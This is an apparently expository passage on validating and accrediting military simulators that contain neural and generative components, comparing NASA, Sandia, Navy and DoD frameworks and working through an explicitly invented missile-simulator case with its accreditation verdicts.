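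Validation level 1 and every higher level require a sound conceptual model. An assumption sheet might meet this requirement for a network. Level 2 also requires agreement with measurements of a similar system, level 3 with measurements of the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 with measurements of the real system in its operating environment. Developers may instead compare a surrogate with a more detailed model, but the surrogate then cannot reach a higher level than the detailed model has met, even if it matches that model perfectly.

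Some of these conditions are too weak for a network. A comparison can count as favourable only if the uncertainty intervals of the model and the referent at least partly overlap, and very wide intervals overlap more easily. Projects must also define their own criteria, which for a learned component should include a maximum interval width. Assessors can rate a proposed use at level 2 only if, among other conditions, it lies within the limits of the model's design. For an ordinary network, this condition excludes almost nothing unless developers add a check that rejects unfamiliar inputs.

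A NASA handbook (2026) applies the standard directly to machine learning. Learned surrogates that support critical decisions get the same credibility evaluation as other models, and they inherit every assumption and limitation of the parent model. The handbook suggests showing that the training data include abnormal conditions and enough noise to prepare the network for noisy inputs, that developers have looked for coincidental patterns, and that there are enough data to fit every parameter with the necessary confidence. The last suggestion is hard to apply literally. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the individual weights. It is more sensible to require confidence in the outputs. NASA also warns that a black-box model may be impossible to evaluate, and that many "open" models come without their training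 data.

Sandia National Laboratories' 2007 Predictive Capability Maturity Model has separate ratings for areas such as physical fidelity, code verification, validation and uncertainty. An accreditor could use it to assess a parent model, but a network trained only on examples may contain no physics to rate.

Peterson and colleagues drew on the Sandia and NASA work for their model development indices, which run from 1 to 9. Assessors rate nine attributes, and the lowest rating becomes the model's level. Level 7 rests on ground or laboratory tests, while level 9 requires measurements from operational conditions and statistical comparisons over the entire relevant range. The scheme suits learned components in one respect, because a model drops to a lower level after a design change and has to regain the higher one. Retraining should count as such a change. However, many of the verification criteria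 concern the quality of the source code, and a network trained on faulty data may still have perfect code. The constructed missile network could not reach level 9, since four clean firings cannot cover the entire range.

The Navy's method begins with the harm a wrong answer could do. *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?* (Hall and Turner, 2025) describes how a naval aviation office applies it. Hall and Turner work for a company that supports such reviews. Users state a specific intended use and derive acceptance criteria from it. Assessors then judge the remaining risk on ten characteristics, grouped under capability, accuracy and usability. If the risk is low, they recommend full accreditation. Otherwise they may recommend accreditation with limitations, accreditation with modifications, or no accreditation. The authority can accept the risk or pay for more work.

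In one example, a simulated missile flew a very different path from the real one, and its miss distance was half the measured value. Analysts fed the measured guidance commands into the simulation, and the simulated missile still flew too low, which pointed to errors in thrust or drag. They could not have made this diagnosis with a network that predicts only the miss distance.

Hall and Turner say that their method works regardless of the availability and quality of validation data. Expert review, supported by comparisons with other models and extensive sensitivity analysis, has to make up for missing or poor data. A network has no mechanism that experts can judge, so missing data should raise the risk rating of a learned component more than that of a conventional model. With that adjustment, the Navy's method seems the best basis for the accreditation decision, because it links each gap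 in the evidence to a consequence. NASA's separate ratings are useful for recording where the gaps are.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on how much the decision relies on the simulator. Under NASA's matrix of consequence against influence, a decision with potentially catastrophic consequences requires full compliance with the standard even if simulation has only moderate influence. If enough live data are available to make that influence minor, managers have discretion. More live flights can therefore improve the estimate and reduce the demands on the simulator.

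### What Pentagon guidance on AI testing covers

The US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of systems that contain AI. For simulators, it refers testers to the ordinary accreditation rules in Instruction 5000.61 and Manual 5000.102. Its procedures do not cover learned parts of the simulator. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so the constructed enemy pilots and infrared generator would be outside its scope even if an authority applied its procedures to simulators.

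Some of the manual's rules for the system under test are still worth borrowing. Programme managers must give test agencies access to training data, and developers must never see the independent test set. But the manual allows that set to include synthetic data. If the generator shared training data with the aircraft, both could have the same error, and the test could miss it.

DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that no procedures or standards for accrediting machine-learning models had been published when it appeared. Its simulation section says that simulators used to test AI need accreditation and explains why this is difficult. A learned system may react to details that people would ignore, so omitting a seemingly minor detail from the simulator can change the system's behaviour. The methods DoD recommends for sparse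 live data also cannot validate a region with no live data if behaviour there may be highly non-linear. The section covers learned models only as the systems being tested, not as parts of the simulator. The guidebook distinguishes a "model" in machine learning from a "model" in simulation. A neural missile model is both, which may be why neither set of rules covers it.

The worked examples in Hall and Turner and in Peterson and colleagues don't include a learned component, so an accreditation authority should expect to write its own criteria.

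### Five possible decisions

The Navy's categories leave open what a limitation or a modification should be. For a learned component, the main choices are these:

| Decision | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| Full accreditation for the stated use | Clean measurements across the whole intended range, and errors too small to change the conclusion |
| Accreditation within a declared range | Clean measurements in part of the range, and tested software that refuses inputs outside it |
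| Use only to find failures | Simulated failures that engineers can confirm in another way, but successes that may be false |
| Replacement by an engineered model | A conventional model that is fast enough for the task, with errors that are no larger and are easier to trace |
| Rejection | Contaminated or missing test data, or serious errors that nobody can explain or limit |

Full accreditation will probably be rare while clean measurements are scarce. A declared range is more practical, and the admissibility ladder for world models requires one from its third level upwards. But a component that refuses too often leaves the main question open. Suppose the software refuses a fraction *r* of missions, and the aircraft succeeds in a fraction *s* of the rest. If every refused mission might have failed, the only guaranteed success rate is *s*(1 − *r*). To show a rate of at least 80%, the authority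 needs

*r* ≤ 1 − 0.80/*s*.

If *s* is 0.92, refusals can make up no more than 13% of missions, even before allowing for other uncertainty.

If the authority allows a simulator to be used only to find failures, it should prohibit anyone from quoting success rates from those runs.

The option of replacing a learned component with an engineered model usually gets too little attention. Developers may need a fast network to train thousands of opponents, but there are far fewer final runs for record. The authority can require the engineered model for those runs and let developers use the network for the rest.

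### Accredited parts and the whole simulator

NASA's handbook recommends assessing individual models first and then the linked or integrated whole. In one example, a thermal model of a telescope passes temperatures to a structural model, which passes deformations to an optical model, so errors can travel only one way. A spacecraft's guidance and control model is more complicated because its parts affect one another through feedback loops.

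The full simulator also contains feedback loops. Radar clutter affects when the aircraft detects an enemy, which changes its manoeuvre, the enemy's shot and where its radar points next. Validators may have tested each learned component on recorded inputs, but in the full simulator its inputs depend on the other learned components, so it may make more errors than it did alone.

Even if the error rates do not rise, they can add up. Let εᵢ be the fraction of missions in which component *i* makes a serious error, and *P* the fraction in which at least one component does. Then

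max εᵢ ≤ *P* ≤ Σ εᵢ.

If each of four components makes a serious error in 5% of missions, the share of missions with at least one serious error, *P*, is between 5% and 20%, and about 18.5% if the errors are independent. An authority that allowed 5% for each component could therefore accredit all four even if a fifth of missions contained a serious error. If all those errors turned failures into successes, a simulated success rate of 90% would correspond to a real one of 70%. The calculation omits missions in which every component stays within its tolerance but several small errors together change the outcome.

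Every measurement of a single component leaves out its interactions with the others, and rating the whole simulation by its weakest component does not solve this. Under Peterson and colleagues' scheme, a simulation reaches level 9 as soon as every model in it does. Their report template does include closed-loop tests in a representative simulation, and an accrediting authority should make passing such tests a separate condition. The authority also needs to compare complete simulated missions with live ones to check the interactions.

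### The constructed decision

The air force asked to use the simulator to estimate the aircraft's success rate against a stated enemy force. The authority refuses accreditation for that use but accredits the simulator, with the changes below, to search for failures that engineers will then confirm by other means. As before, the case and its figures are invented.

| Component in the constructed simulator | Verdict | Main reason | Limits |
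|---|---|---|---|
| Neural missile fly-out model | Replace with its engineered parent in runs for record | Only four clean firings, none below 8 km, and an unknown burn time | The network may still be used to train opponents; the parent needs its own accreditation |
| Radar clutter generator | Reject as submitted | Developers split sweeps from the same flights between training and testing | Resubmit with results from whole flights kept out of training; use a conventional clutter formula until then |
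| Generated infrared scene | Accredit for clear views only | The aircraft finds fewer targets in generated clear views (81%) than in real ones (90%) | Software refuses scenes with decoys or cloud; valid only for the tested version of the recognition software |
| Learned enemy pilots | Use only to find failures | They have not been shown to turn away as often as pilots in the exercises | Engineers replay each enemy win with the parent missile model; nobody may quote a success rate |

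Each verdict lapses if developers retrain the component.

Running the parent model in place of the missile network is practical. If every mission involves four missiles, 1,000 missions need 4,000 runs. At three minutes each, these take about ten hours on 20 processors. The parent's own errors remain, but engineers can vary its burn time directly and see the effect without generating new training data and fitting another network.

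The original 900 successes in 1,000 missions cannot support the purchase, because they came from a simulator that included the rejected clutter generator and scenes now outside the infrared generator's range. The corrected rate of 0.75 from the 20 paired flights was too uncertain to decide the purchase, and it applies only to the old simulator. The validators can keep the live results, but they must simulate all 20 missions again with the revised components. If the old missile network scored the enemy shots, they must also recalculate which of those shots would have hit.

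The success claim therefore remains unproven. The authority should not report 90% with a list of reservations, because the aircraft's buyers would probably see the number without the list. It can report that the aircraft succeeded in 15 of 20 live missions against friendly pilots playing the enemy, and that a specially trained opponent cut its simulated success rate to 55%. The first job is to get the missile's burn time from existing radar tracks, because that requires no new flight.
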